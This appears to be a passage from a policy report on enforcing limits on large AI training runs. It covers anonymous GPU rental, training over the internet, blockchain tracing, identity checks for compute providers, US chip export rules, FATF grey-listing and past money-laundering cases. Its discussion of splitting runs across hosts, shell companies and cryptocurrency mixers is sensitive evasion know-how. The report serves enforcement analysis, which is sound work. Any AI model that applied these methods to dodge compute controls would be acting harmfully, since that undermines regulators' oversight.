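Buying 1,000 H100s, enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 290 days, would cost about $35 million. Renting them for that long at $2 per GPU-hour would cost less than half as much and leave the developer with no hardware for inspectors to find afterwards.

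The supply of GPUs would limit a developer renting anonymously more than money would. To finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 90 days, the developer would need 3,200 H100s from hosts that don't ask for a name, which is several times Akash's entire stock in 2025. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would need only 320, which a few dozen hosts could supply. Anonymous marketplaces are therefore a poor way to evade the looser proposed training limits, but a more plausible way to evade the strictest.

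### Training over the internet

GPUs from a few dozen hosts would be in different buildings, probably in different countries. That makes training harder because the GPUs each work on different data and must regularly combine their results. For a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), one full exchange in 16-bit arithmetic is 144 gigabytes. Sending that takes about three seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link inside a data centre, compared with 38 minutes over a 500-megabit-per-second internet connection.

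Researchers have found ways to train models while exchanging less data between GPUs. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team described DiLoCo, a method in which each group of GPUs trains separately for hundreds of steps before sharing an update. In tests on small models with eight groups, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later projects also compress the updates.

Two public projects show how far these methods had come by early 2026. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (pieces of text) in 2024, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. A larger project, Covenant-72B, finished training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens in early 2026. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

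- INTELLECT-1: 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP
- Covenant-72B: 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Covenant-72B therefore used about half as much compute as the strictest proposed limit and about 5% of 10²⁵. The second project used eight times as much compute as the first, less than a year and a half later, and another eightfold increase would reach almost 4 × 10²⁴. The internet constrains this route, but a ban lasting decades could not rely on that constraint.

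The earlier run, INTELLECT-1, took about 42 days. Its average pace suggests that a covert developer would need nearly two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 100 H100s in one place could do it in 290 days. Hosts joined and left during the run, so it rarely had all 112 GPUs.

Splitting a training run among many hosts also makes it less visible to each of them. If a developer rents 1,000 GPUs from one provider, training is efficient, but that provider sees a customer using 1,000 GPUs around the clock for months. If the developer rents 20 GPUs from each of 50 providers, each provider sees only 20, but training slows down and the 50 sites have to keep exchanging large amounts of data.

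### Following a payment on a blockchain

Investigators use blockchain analytics to link addresses on a public ledger to each other and to known people or services. The software first groups addresses that fund the same bitcoin payment. The same person probably controls them, because spending from each one requires its secret key. Investigators then label the groups they recognise, for example by making a small payment to an exchange, which swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and noting which address receives it. Where the law requires KYC checks, the exchange has its customers' names.

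Suppose a trading company buys $500,000 of stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar, on an exchange and sends them through two of its own addresses to a GPU marketplace. An analyst who has labelled the marketplace's address can trace the payment back through both addresses to the exchange and ask who the customer was. The exchange will name the trading company. If that is a shell company, the investigator still has to find its beneficial owner, as with a wire transfer.

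Little public evidence exists on how often this kind of tracing is wrong. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), the computer scientist Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues tested a rule for guessing which address receives the payer's change. They estimated that a simple version was wrong 13% of the time, and brought the estimate below 1% by adding exceptions. Even then, the rule merged several unrelated services, including a large exchange and the drug market Silk Road, into one group of 1.6 million addresses, so they tightened it again. They estimated the errors from later activity on the ledger because they had no list of the addresses' real owners.

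The accuracy of commercial tools has also been questioned in court. In 2024 a jury convicted Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a service for hiding the origin of bitcoins. An employee of the analytics company Chainalysis testified in the case that she did not know of scientific evidence for the accuracy of its software. The judge admitted the tracing evidence anyway, but that does not supply an error rate. Results for bitcoin also may not apply to stablecoins, because a stablecoin payment normally comes from a single address, so the rule about two addresses does not help.

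A small error rate can still produce many false leads. If a marketplace has 20,000 honest customers and the software wrongly links 1% of them to a suspicious service, investigators looking for one covert developer will have 200 innocent people to rule out. This is manageable if they use the links as a reason to request records, but not if the marketplace automatically bans everyone the software flags.

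FATF also extended its wire transfer rules to cryptocurrency in 2019. Its "travel rule" requires an exchange to send the names of the payer and recipient with a transfer, though countries may apply lighter requirements to transfers below $1,000. The rule works only when a regulated business at each end can send and receive the names. A GPU host that takes payment into its own wallet is not a regulated business of this kind, so the customer's exchange has the names but nowhere to send them.

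Tether and Circle, which issue the main stablecoins, can freeze their tokens at an address, even one outside any exchange. This is more useful against someone renting GPUs than against someone who has already bought servers and would keep them. A renter pays as the job runs, so a freeze could stop the training once the deposit ran out. Investigators would have to identify the wallet before the run finished. Services that mix many people's funds and privacy-focused cryptocurrencies can make that much harder, often leaving investigators only the points where money enters or leaves the system to examine.

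### Cryptocurrency and shell companies together

Shell companies and cryptocurrency are often used together. In 2026, FinCEN warned banks about scam centres in Southeast Asia that persuade victims, many of them American, to put money into fake cryptocurrency investments. The operators hire professional launderers, who set up shell companies, open accounts, and send the proceeds as stablecoins to exchanges outside the United States. A covert developer could presumably hire similar launderers.

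FinCEN analysed 33,904 reports of suspected scams from September 2023 to the end of 2025, covering about $12.7 billion. That is around 280 reports a week, compared with six a week under the Russian export-control alert, so banks can report cryptocurrency transactions in large numbers. But scam victims notice their money is gone and complain to their banks. When someone rents GPUs for a forbidden purpose, the host gets paid and the customer gets the computing power, so neither has a reason to complain.

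Iran is a closer parallel because it uses cryptocurrency to buy things. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts Iran with North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars' worth. In September 2025, the US Justice Department sought forfeiture of a wallet connected to an Iranian company that makes navigation modules for military drones. Arnold writes that the company used Tether's stablecoin to bypass ordinary payment processors. American investigators evidently identified at least one such wallet. But Arnold notes that North Korea began using cryptocurrency in 2016 and that enforcement took several years to catch up, far longer than any of the training runs in the table.

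### Identity checks by compute providers

Tracing payments would matter less if companies that rent out GPUs knew their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how US cloud companies could adopt the KYC checks that banks use. Egan and Heim credit Microsoft with proposing the idea earlier. At the time, American cloud companies were not required to verify who was renting advanced AI chips.

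Under the proposed scheme, a customer about to exceed a set total of operations would have to name its directors and beneficial owners, with their dates of birth, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing power was for, and find out whether the customer was renting it to someone else. It would report customers to the government if they had high-risk features, such as strong links to a country of concern or funding from an unclear source.

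A GPU rental provider already bills by the chip-hour, so it can measure how much compute a customer uses without inspecting the customer's work. It can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip maker cannot take back a chip it has sold. These advantages make renting easier to police than buying, if someone carries out the checks.

Under a ban, the threshold may need to be lower than Egan and Heim suggested. They proposed starting at the computing power used to train models such as GPT-4, so that the rules would affect only a handful of customers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the 10²⁵ run in the table and 20 times the strictest proposed limit. To enforce that limit, providers would have to check many more customers, including those who spend about $1.4 million.

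Egan and Heim also expect customers to split projects to stay below the threshold, as people do with cash deposits. They propose requiring each provider to check whether several accounts belong to the same customer, and requiring providers to share information with each other. American competition law may restrict such sharing, so they ask the government for guidance on what the law allows.

A rule might not be enough by itself. Egan and Heim write that banks often ignored the US reporting law in its early years, when regulators did not enforce it. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Cloud companies might also ignore a rule if they saw little risk of a fine.

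Arnold's RUSI paper adopts the idea for a different purpose, calling for "compute-KYC" to stop sanctioned countries from renting the capacity to run AI agents that could manage shell companies and move money with little human help. Running agents can take far less computing power than training a frontier model, so rules written for this purpose might cover far more customers than Egan and Heim intended.

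The same paper also gives a serious reason not to rely on identity checks. Arnold warns that generative AI can mass-produce convincing passports, bank statements and company records, and can fill in shell companies' paperwork without the mistakes that often expose them. North Korean IT workers have already deceived employers who hired them remotely, and an American woman went to prison for helping them get jobs at 309 US companies. A provider that only receives an uploaded passport should not expect to detect deception better than an employer, who usually interviews staff and speaks to them every week.

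Some of Arnold's warnings are forecasts, based partly on interviews, rather than descriptions of known cases. He quotes FATF's 2025 view that evidence on AI in proliferation financing was "too nascent to draw conclusions". There is good evidence that forged documents are a danger, but much less is known about whether AI agents can run a whole evasion network.

### What US law requires

The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 requiring identity checks for cloud customers. American providers would have had to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to record how each customer paid, including any cryptocurrency wallet, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked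 the executive order that called for the reports on AI training.

Congress then considered giving the department broader powers. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology as well as physical exports. It would not impose any restrictions itself, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that BIS would still have to decide which technology, customers and countries to cover.

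The bill then stalled in the Senate, as an earlier version had after September 2024. The Senate had still not passed it by 17 November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In early December, congressional leaders cleared three other chip bills for the annual defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act.

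BIS acted without waiting for Congress. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that, under the rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that red flag before shipping. The rule also covers computing power rented through an intermediary, and chips already installed if the data centre later changes how it uses them.

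This rule could put pressure on anonymous marketplaces without regulating them directly. A data centre that offers its GPUs on a marketplace to unnamed customers will struggle to show an exporter who is using them. But the threshold of about 750 H100s leaves out small hosts, and the rule would not apply to a covert developer in Europe.

The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS now says that an October 2023 rule already prohibited exporting chips to other countries to provide computing power to Chinese companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. If a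 court rejects that reading, some of the controls may depend on Congress passing the Act.

Voluntary measures are weaker. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the proposed Cloud Security Act of June 2026 would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to. Nvidia has reportedly told customers that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs could comply while renting 5,000 to a single Chinese customer, enough to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in under two months.

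### Privacy and providers with no central operator

Companies rent computing power to work on confidential products, and some cloud services use "confidential computing", which prevents even the provider from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim argue that providers can check customers without breaching this confidentiality, because a provider can learn a good deal from the number of chips, the hours used and how the customer wants the chips connected. But the provider can't always tell from this information whether a customer is training a model or running one for millions of users. Under a ban on training, it would often have to ask for more evidence or accept the customer's word.

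Checking small customers raises a harder privacy problem than checking large ones. A company that spends $1.4 million on computing power can reasonably expect to have to identify itself, and many already do when they sign a contract. But to find out whether forty small accounts belong to one customer, a provider needs information about all forty, which means collecting identity data from students and hobbyists too. As a compromise, providers could keep only payment and contact details for small accounts, and request passports and ownership records when several accounts share a card, wallet or network connection.

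Decentralised marketplaces raise a different objection, because there may be no company to carry out the checks. In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not use its emergency sanctions powers to block the unchangeable programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' funds, because the programs had no owner and were not property. A government that tried to require passport checks in Akash's software might face a similar problem.

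GPUs, however, always have a physical location and somebody who pays for their electricity. A law could require each host to check its own customers, whatever software matched them. This would be realistic for a data centre with hundreds of H100s, but much less so for thousands of people with one or two gaming cards each. Those people's machines are also less useful to a covert developer because they have less memory and slower connections.

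Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which unmonitored hosts could have at most 16 H100-equivalents each. A developer would need 63 such hosts to gather 1,000 H100s, and that many would be hard to find and slow to train on. But 100 H100s would take only seven hosts, and Prime Intellect has already trained a model over the internet on about 100 chips. Even unmonitored hosts would therefore need to check anyone who rented most of their GPUs for months at a time.

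## Grey-listing and other pressure on transshipment hubs

Ownership registries, customs inspections and identity checks at GPU hosts work only where a government enforces them. A transshipment hub may have little reason to enforce them, because re-exports bring business to its ports, warehouses and banks, and the smugglers may be breaking another country's law rather than its own. According to FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025), such hubs attract illicit buyers because their banks serve customers from all over the world, their ports are well connected, and traders in their free trade zones can often repackage goods with little oversight.

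Other governments can press a hub to do more by putting it on FATF's grey list, threatening its banks, or requiring a licence for every shipment of chips it receives.

### How FATF listed and released the UAE

FATF and nine regional bodies assess countries in rounds. Experts from other countries study a country's laws, visit it, and rate both the laws and how well they work. A country with enough bad ratings goes to a review group and normally has a year to improve. If FATF's members are still dissatisfied, they put the country on the grey list and agree on an action plan with its government, which reports on progress several times a year. Once the government has completed the plan, a team visits to check, and the members decide whether to take the country off the list.

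The United Arab Emirates (UAE) received a highly critical evaluation in 2020, according to Vixio's *FATF Takes UAE Off Greylist* (2024). The evaluators were concerned that few money-laundering cases reached court, particularly in Dubai, and that the country had 39 separate company registries. FATF added the UAE to its grey list on 4 March 2022 and removed it on 23 February 2024, according to National Law Review's *The UAE Exits FATF's Grey List* (2024). The UAE's stay of about two years was short compared with Pakistan's four, but almost four years still passed between its evaluation and its removal. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP one after another.

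FATF's seven-item action plan for the UAE included more money-laundering prosecutions, better suspicious transaction reports, more resources for the FIU and action against sanctions evasion. When FATF removed the country from the grey list, it recognised reforms including an executive office to counter money laundering, a special court for financial crime and new guidelines for banks and other businesses, according to Investment International (2024).

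Critics objected that controlled goods were still reaching Russia through the UAE. The Free Russia Foundation, an advocacy group, used customs data to estimate that Emirati exports of electronic parts to Russia rose sevenfold in 2022, to about $283 million. The UAE was still on the EU's own high-risk list when FATF took it off the grey list, as Reuters noted in *UAE dropped from FATF's financial crime watch list in win for nation* (2024). Two months later, the European Parliament voted against removing it from the EU list, partly because of Russian sanctions evasion. The EU removed it in 2025.

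The electronics trade grew sevenfold in the same year that FATF listed the UAE, but this does not mean the UAE cheated on its action plan. It could complete every item without stopping any electronics shipments, because the item on sanctions evasion concerned UN sanctions, and the Security Council has imposed none on Russia, which can veto them.

Vietnam is a closer parallel for chips. FATF grey-listed it in June 2023 and still had it on the list at the end of 2025. During those years, traders apparently moved restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam to Hong Kong and China, according to shipment records that C4ADS analysed. FATF had not asked Vietnam to stop that trade either.

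### What a listing costs

A listing puts pressure on a country mainly through banks and investors. Many banks apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, though FATF doesn't tell them to. When the UAE came off the list, an analyst at Moody's Analytics said the country could expect smoother foreign-currency transactions, lower fees between banks, and more trade and investment, according to Bloomberg's *UAE Removed From Watchdog's Dirty Money List in Fast Turnaround* (2024).

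*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, gives the best-known estimate of the cost of grey-listing. It covers 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and uses a machine-learning method to select which other influences on capital flows, such as growth and interest rates, to control for. It finds that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

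*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, finds a smaller effect. It uses a similar statistical adjustment, but also compares flows just before and just after FATF announces a listing, when little else should have changed. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and the effect on outflows was smaller and less certain. The two papers use different units, so it helps to apply them to an imaginary country with a GDP of $400 billion a year, or $100 billion a quarter:

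- IMF paper: 7.6% × $400 billion ≈ $30 billion a year
- Inter-American Development Bank paper: 1.3% to 2.6% × $100 billion = $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a quarter, or about $5 billion to $10 billion if the fall lasts a year

An earlier study, *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016), found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

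The UAE's experience does not fit the IMF estimate well. Its GDP was about $500 billion in 2022, so a fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP would have been $38 billion a year. UN figures show foreign direct investment rising from about $23 billion in 2022 to $31 billion in 2023, while the country was on the list. Direct investment is only one kind of capital inflow, and it might have grown faster without the listing. But a rich hub with other attractions can probably withstand a listing better than most of the countries in the IMF sample, and many of the chips go to such hubs.

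### Why chips are not yet FATF's business

FATF could not list Malaysia today for letting AI chips reach China. Its closest rules cover proliferation financing. Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has sanctioned over weapons of mass destruction. FATF defines proliferation-financing risk "strictly and only" as the risk that someone will breach or evade those sanctions, or that a country will fail to apply them. In June 2025 the sanctions covered only North Korea, but the UN sanctions on Iran returned that September over Russian and Chinese objections. A company that smuggles AI chips in breach of US law falls outside the rule unless it is working for someone on a UN list.

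FATF's standards cover chip smuggling indirectly, because they require every country to criminalise laundering the proceeds of smuggling or fraud. However, breaking American export law is not automatically an offence in Malaysia. FATF's report illustrates the problem with the case of two French companies that bought foreign electronics and sold them through a Middle Eastern or North African intermediary to a Russian defence supplier. France's FIU led an operation to freeze €1 million of the companies' assets. The United States had sanctioned the companies and their owner, but France and the EU had not, and the report warns that such differences could let the money escape.

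An AI treaty could fill the gap in at least two ways. The Security Council could order countries to freeze the assets of named people and companies involved in prohibited training, and FATF could extend Recommendation 7 to cover that order. Alternatively, FATF's members could add prohibited training to the crimes that every country's money-laundering law must cover, as they did with tax crimes in 2012. They could then list a country for failing to enforce the new rule.

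Neither change is likely without the support of both China and the United States. Each has a veto in the Security Council, and FATF's members make decisions by consensus. China has been a member since 2007, and Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia are also members. The UAE is represented through the Gulf Cooperation Council, another member. If China and the United States had both signed the treaty, they could probably persuade most of the others. But if one of them were suspected of cheating, it could try to protect itself and the hubs that supplied it.

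Past disputes suggest this is a serious problem. When the United States pushed to list Pakistan in 2018, China was reportedly among the members that resisted before giving way. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by the end of 2025 it had not added Russia to either of its lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. In 2024, Russia used its Security Council veto to end the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Many countries had relied on that panel's reports to assess their own risks.

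Countries don't always enforce the rules they agree on. The Security Council first sanctioned North Korea's weapons programme in 2006. By April 2025, only 16% of 194 assessed countries were applying UN proliferation sanctions with high or substantial effectiveness. The share was 45% among FATF members and 10% among the rest. Nearly half of the countries that answered FATF's questionnaire had not established whether they were vulnerable to proliferation financing, and six more concluded that they were not. In its report, FATF proposes agreeing on an official definition of proliferation financing within five years. A new rule on compute could take at least as long to become effective.

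### Threatening foreign banks

The United States can act faster by threatening to exclude foreign banks from its financial system. On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed an order allowing the Treasury to punish foreign banks for significant transactions involving Russia's military-industrial base, including those for certain electronics and machine tools. The Treasury could freeze a bank's US assets or restrict its correspondent accounts without proving that the bank knew what a payment was for. Such measures are called secondary sanctions because they punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even if their own country allows it.

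Turkish banks soon began delaying or refusing payments from Russia. Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower in February 2024 than a year earlier, and over the full year they fell by about 21%, from roughly $10.9 billion to $8.6 billion. The Treasury achieved this largely by frightening banks, as it did not sanction one in a transit country until January 2025, when it listed Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan.

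The Emirati evidence is less clear. News agencies reported in March 2024 that large Emirati banks had suspended some accounts linked to Russian trade. But in August 2025 the Emirati president put trade with Russia at $11.5 billion, compared with the roughly $9 billion a Russian minister had reported for 2022. If the order reduced Emirati trade at all, the reduction does not seem to have lasted.

Both countries' totals include lawful products such as food and gold, so they don't measure how many controlled goods reached Russia. Some of the decline in Turkish exports may have been lawful trade that banks no longer wanted to handle. Turkey also tightened its own controls on sensitive exports, so the American threat may not be the only cause of the decline.

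A similar order could threaten banks that handle large payments for unregistered AI servers. It could take effect within weeks, without FATF's agreement. But a bank that cannot tell from a wire transfer whether the money is for GPUs would have to ask all electronics importers for documents or refuse their business. The threat would also have little effect on a bank that does not need dollars.

### Licensing the chips

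A licence requirement can stop chips before they leave the seller, without the government having to find the payment. For more than two years, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a US licence, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. BIS's November 2026 rule ended these licence-free purchases for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

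BIS will review applications for these countries case by case. ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that it will consider how well each country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement. Like the grey list, this review gives governments a reason to improve, but BIS judges conduct directly related to chips. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, as Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* explains.

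American chip policy has little connection to FATF's grey list. None of the four hubs in the table was on it at the end of 2025, yet their access to chips varies widely.

| Place | FATF grey list | US treatment of advanced AI chips since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Not listed | Licence required, with case-by-case review; exemption for recipients with a US headquarters or parent |
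| Malaysia | Not listed | Same as Singapore |
| Hong Kong | Not listed | Same as mainland China: BIS normally refuses licences, but considers some less powerful chips case by case |
| UAE | Listed March 2022 to February 2024 | BIS normally grants licences; approved parties do not need one |

The UAE is the only one of the four that FATF has grey-listed, and it now has the easiest access to chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) reports that in July 2026 BIS moved the UAE to a favoured group of countries and named parties there that could receive advanced chips without a licence. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) describes the earlier policy as a mixed signal because the United States had treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*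 (2026) reports that BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for American security interests and its commitments to protect sensitive technology. Two of those three reasons concern the alliance, so a country can evidently improve its access to chips through diplomacy as well as better enforcement.

Malaysia's permit rule requires anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. That gives officials time to check the buyer before the chips leave. But smugglers who declare servers as computer parts do not apply for permits, and the gap in Malaysia's trade figures suggests some earlier shipments left without an export record.

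A licence can also set conditions on who uses the chips after delivery, which checks on re-exports cannot control. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

The exemption for American companies is a weakness, since smugglers can use American companies, as Hao Global did. The monthly reports on exempt shipments would at least give investigators a list of recipients to check. Licensing also depends on American control of the supply, so the rule would do nothing about a covert cluster built from Chinese chips that contain no US technology.

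Transshipment hubs also face pressure from China. Its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation over the November rule, and its foreign ministry accused the US of misusing export controls, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. A government that depends on trade with both countries may prefer to enforce the rule quietly, or only when the US is monitoring enforcement.

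### The fairness objection

Poorer countries have long complained that grey-listing punishes them for failing to meet standards that richer countries wrote. The 20 places on the list at the end of 2025 included Monaco and Bulgaria, but also Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, whose governments have more urgent problems than bank supervision. A listing can also make banks drop honest customers, including migrants' families and small exporters.

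FATF's treatment of the United States makes the complaint more persuasive. FATF rated the country non-compliant on company ownership in 2016 but did not grey-list it, because its results in other areas were much better. FATF raised that rating in 2024 after the Corporate Transparency Act took effect, a year before the Treasury exempted American companies from the act.

FATF has accepted part of the criticism. In October 2024, it decided to focus its reviews on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries up to two years to improve before it considers listing them. FATF can also reply that exempting poor countries altogether would encourage launderers to use them, because criminals look for weak controls.

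The objection about poverty is weaker for chips, since Singapore and the UAE are among the richest places in the world. Officials in Malaysia, a middle-income country, could reasonably object instead to paying to stop smugglers from supplying China when the United States allows chip sales there itself. It approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that Head Topics attributes to a House committee. A worldwide ban would remove that inconsistency if it applied the same limits to everyone.

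A compute standard could also exempt most poor countries by applying only to countries that import more than, for example, 10,000 H100-equivalents a year. Smugglers might then move to a country below the threshold. But if that country normally imports few servers, even one $35 million shipment of 1,000 H100s could stand out in its trade statistics, provided someone declared the goods correctly.

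## How long large laundering schemes ran, and who exposed them

A covert training run could finish within a year of the chips arriving, so exposure of the buyer may come too late to stop it. Five large schemes give a rough idea of how long exposure takes: suspicious payments through Danske Bank's Estonian branch, the looting of the Malaysian state fund 1MDB, a drug-money network at TD Bank, the hidden dollar payments of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, and the nuclear black market run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. In three of them, within months of the start, somebody had good reason to act, but the scheme continued for years.

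### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

In February 2007 Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, took over a bank in Estonia that served several thousand customers from Russia and other countries. According to the law firm Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), about €200 billion passed through these customers' accounts by the end of 2015. That averages about €60 million a day, so the price of 10,000 H100s would have passed through in less than a week. The firm expected a large part of the money to be suspicious but could not say how much. Danske had commissioned the investigation, and the firm declined to call it impartial because it also advised the bank on other matters.

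The warnings began almost at once. In 2007 Estonia's financial regulator criticised the branch, and Russia's central bank passed on a warning about possible tax evasion and money laundering worth "billions of rubles monthly". The Estonian regulator ordered improvements. Two years later it concluded that the branch had made them, according to Denmark's financial regulator (the Danish FSA). In 2010 Danske's executives asked why their branch accounted for 30% of Estonia's suspicious activity reports (SARs). A colleague told them that Danske had higher standards than other banks there.

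In 2013 one of the branch's US correspondent banks ended the relationship over money-laundering concerns. A Danish court order, Danmarks Domstole's *Kendelse om edition*, identifies the bank as JPMorgan. Another correspondent apparently agreed to take on the branch's payments.

That December Howard Wilkinson, an employee in Estonia, emailed an executive and three departments at the bank. He wrote that a customer had filed false accounts with Britain's public company registry, and that the branch had kept serving the customer and even helped it correct the "error" with more false accounts. Danske's auditors went to Estonia in February 2014. A branch employee told them that the bank did not identify some owners because doing so could cause trouble for the clients if Russian authorities asked. The compliance department still saw no reason to inform the regulator. The legal department hired outside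 investigators, but two executives cancelled the inquiry.

The branch closed most of the accounts in the second half of 2015, after its last dollar correspondent bank left and the Estonian regulator issued another harsh report. The public learned of the affair in March 2017 from press reports about a huge Russian laundering scheme. Most of the Danske customers linked to that scheme joined the branch between 2011 and 2013, according to the Danish regulator's findings, published through GlobeNewswire. If Danske had shut the business after the 2007 warnings, those customers could not have used it. Berlingske's *Money Laundering at Danske Bank* revealed the whistleblower's warning, and OCCRP's *Russia Laundered Millions via Danske Bank Estonia* (2018) also reported it.

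In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion. It admitted lying to US banks about its customers and controls while sending $160 billion through those banks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. Correspondent banks depend on what a foreign bank tells them about its customers.

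### 1MDB

The Malaysian government created 1MDB in 2009 to pay for economic development. Officials and their associates, including the financier Jho Low, allegedly took more than $4.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Over $1 Billion in Misappropriated 1MDB Funds Now Repatriated to Malaysia*. PBS's *U.S. goes after $1 billion taken from Malaysian fund* describes how they moved the money through shell companies and accounts in Singapore, Switzerland, Luxembourg and the United States.

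In September 2009 the fund sent $700 million to a company that Low controlled, supposedly for a joint venture with the oil company PetroSaudi. The fund's directors objected within weeks, and its chairman resigned in October. But the money kept moving for another five years. Then Xavier Justo, a former PetroSaudi employee, gave thousands of internal files to the journalist Clare Rewcastle Brown, who published the story in February 2015.

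Malaysian investigators froze several accounts that July. The same month, Prime Minister Najib Razak, whose own account had received some of the money, replaced the attorney general, and the new one cleared him. US prosecutors took the first big action that Malaysia's government could not stop. They went to court in July 2016 to seize more than $1 billion of assets, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seeks to Recover Approximately $540 Million Obtained from Corruption* recounts.

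### TD Bank, North Korea and A.Q. Khan

TD Bank is the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion. Between January 2018 and February 2021, a network led by Da Ying Sze moved more than $470 million through it, mostly by depositing drug dealers' cash in accounts under other people's names. Sze gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank filed the required cash reports but left his name off more than 500 of them.

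Branch staff knew something was wrong. In August 2020 one branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Later that year another manager told his superiors that the tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. Federal agents investigating drug money caught Sze, who pleaded guilty in February 2022. The press connected the case to TD in May 2024, and the bank pleaded guilty that October and agreed to pay about $3 billion. For years its software had not monitored any domestic automated transfers and had missed most cheques. A company could use either method to pay an American distributor for servers.

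The Foreign Trade Bank handles much of North Korea's foreign currency. The US Treasury sanctioned it in March 2013, which should have cut it off from the dollar. Prosecutors allege that its employees then used more than 250 front companies and secret branches in countries including China and Russia to make over $2.5 billion in payments, many of them through US banks. When a bank blocked one front company, they allegedly switched to another. The United States seized some of the money before unsealing charges against 33 people in May 2020. Most of the defendants are beyond the reach of US authorities, and no court has tried them. Prosecutors haven't said what first led them to the network.

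Khan's network most resembles a covert purchase of compute because its customers wanted equipment. Khan had built Pakistan's uranium-enrichment plant with parts and designs from Europe, and his network began selling the technology to Iran in 1987. It later supplied North Korea and Libya, which by most estimates paid up to $100 million. Front companies in Dubai placed orders with engineering firms, including a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts and said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry.

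In 1995, United Nations inspectors found an early clue, a 1990 Iraqi memo describing an offer of help from Khan. The Iraqis had suspected a trap, Pakistan denied everything, and the inspectors got no further. By April 2000, according to Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence, analysts believed that Khan was supplying a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. Britain and the United States kept watching to learn more about the network. In October 2003, they had a ship carrying the network's centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy, and Khan confessed on television the following February.

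### The delays

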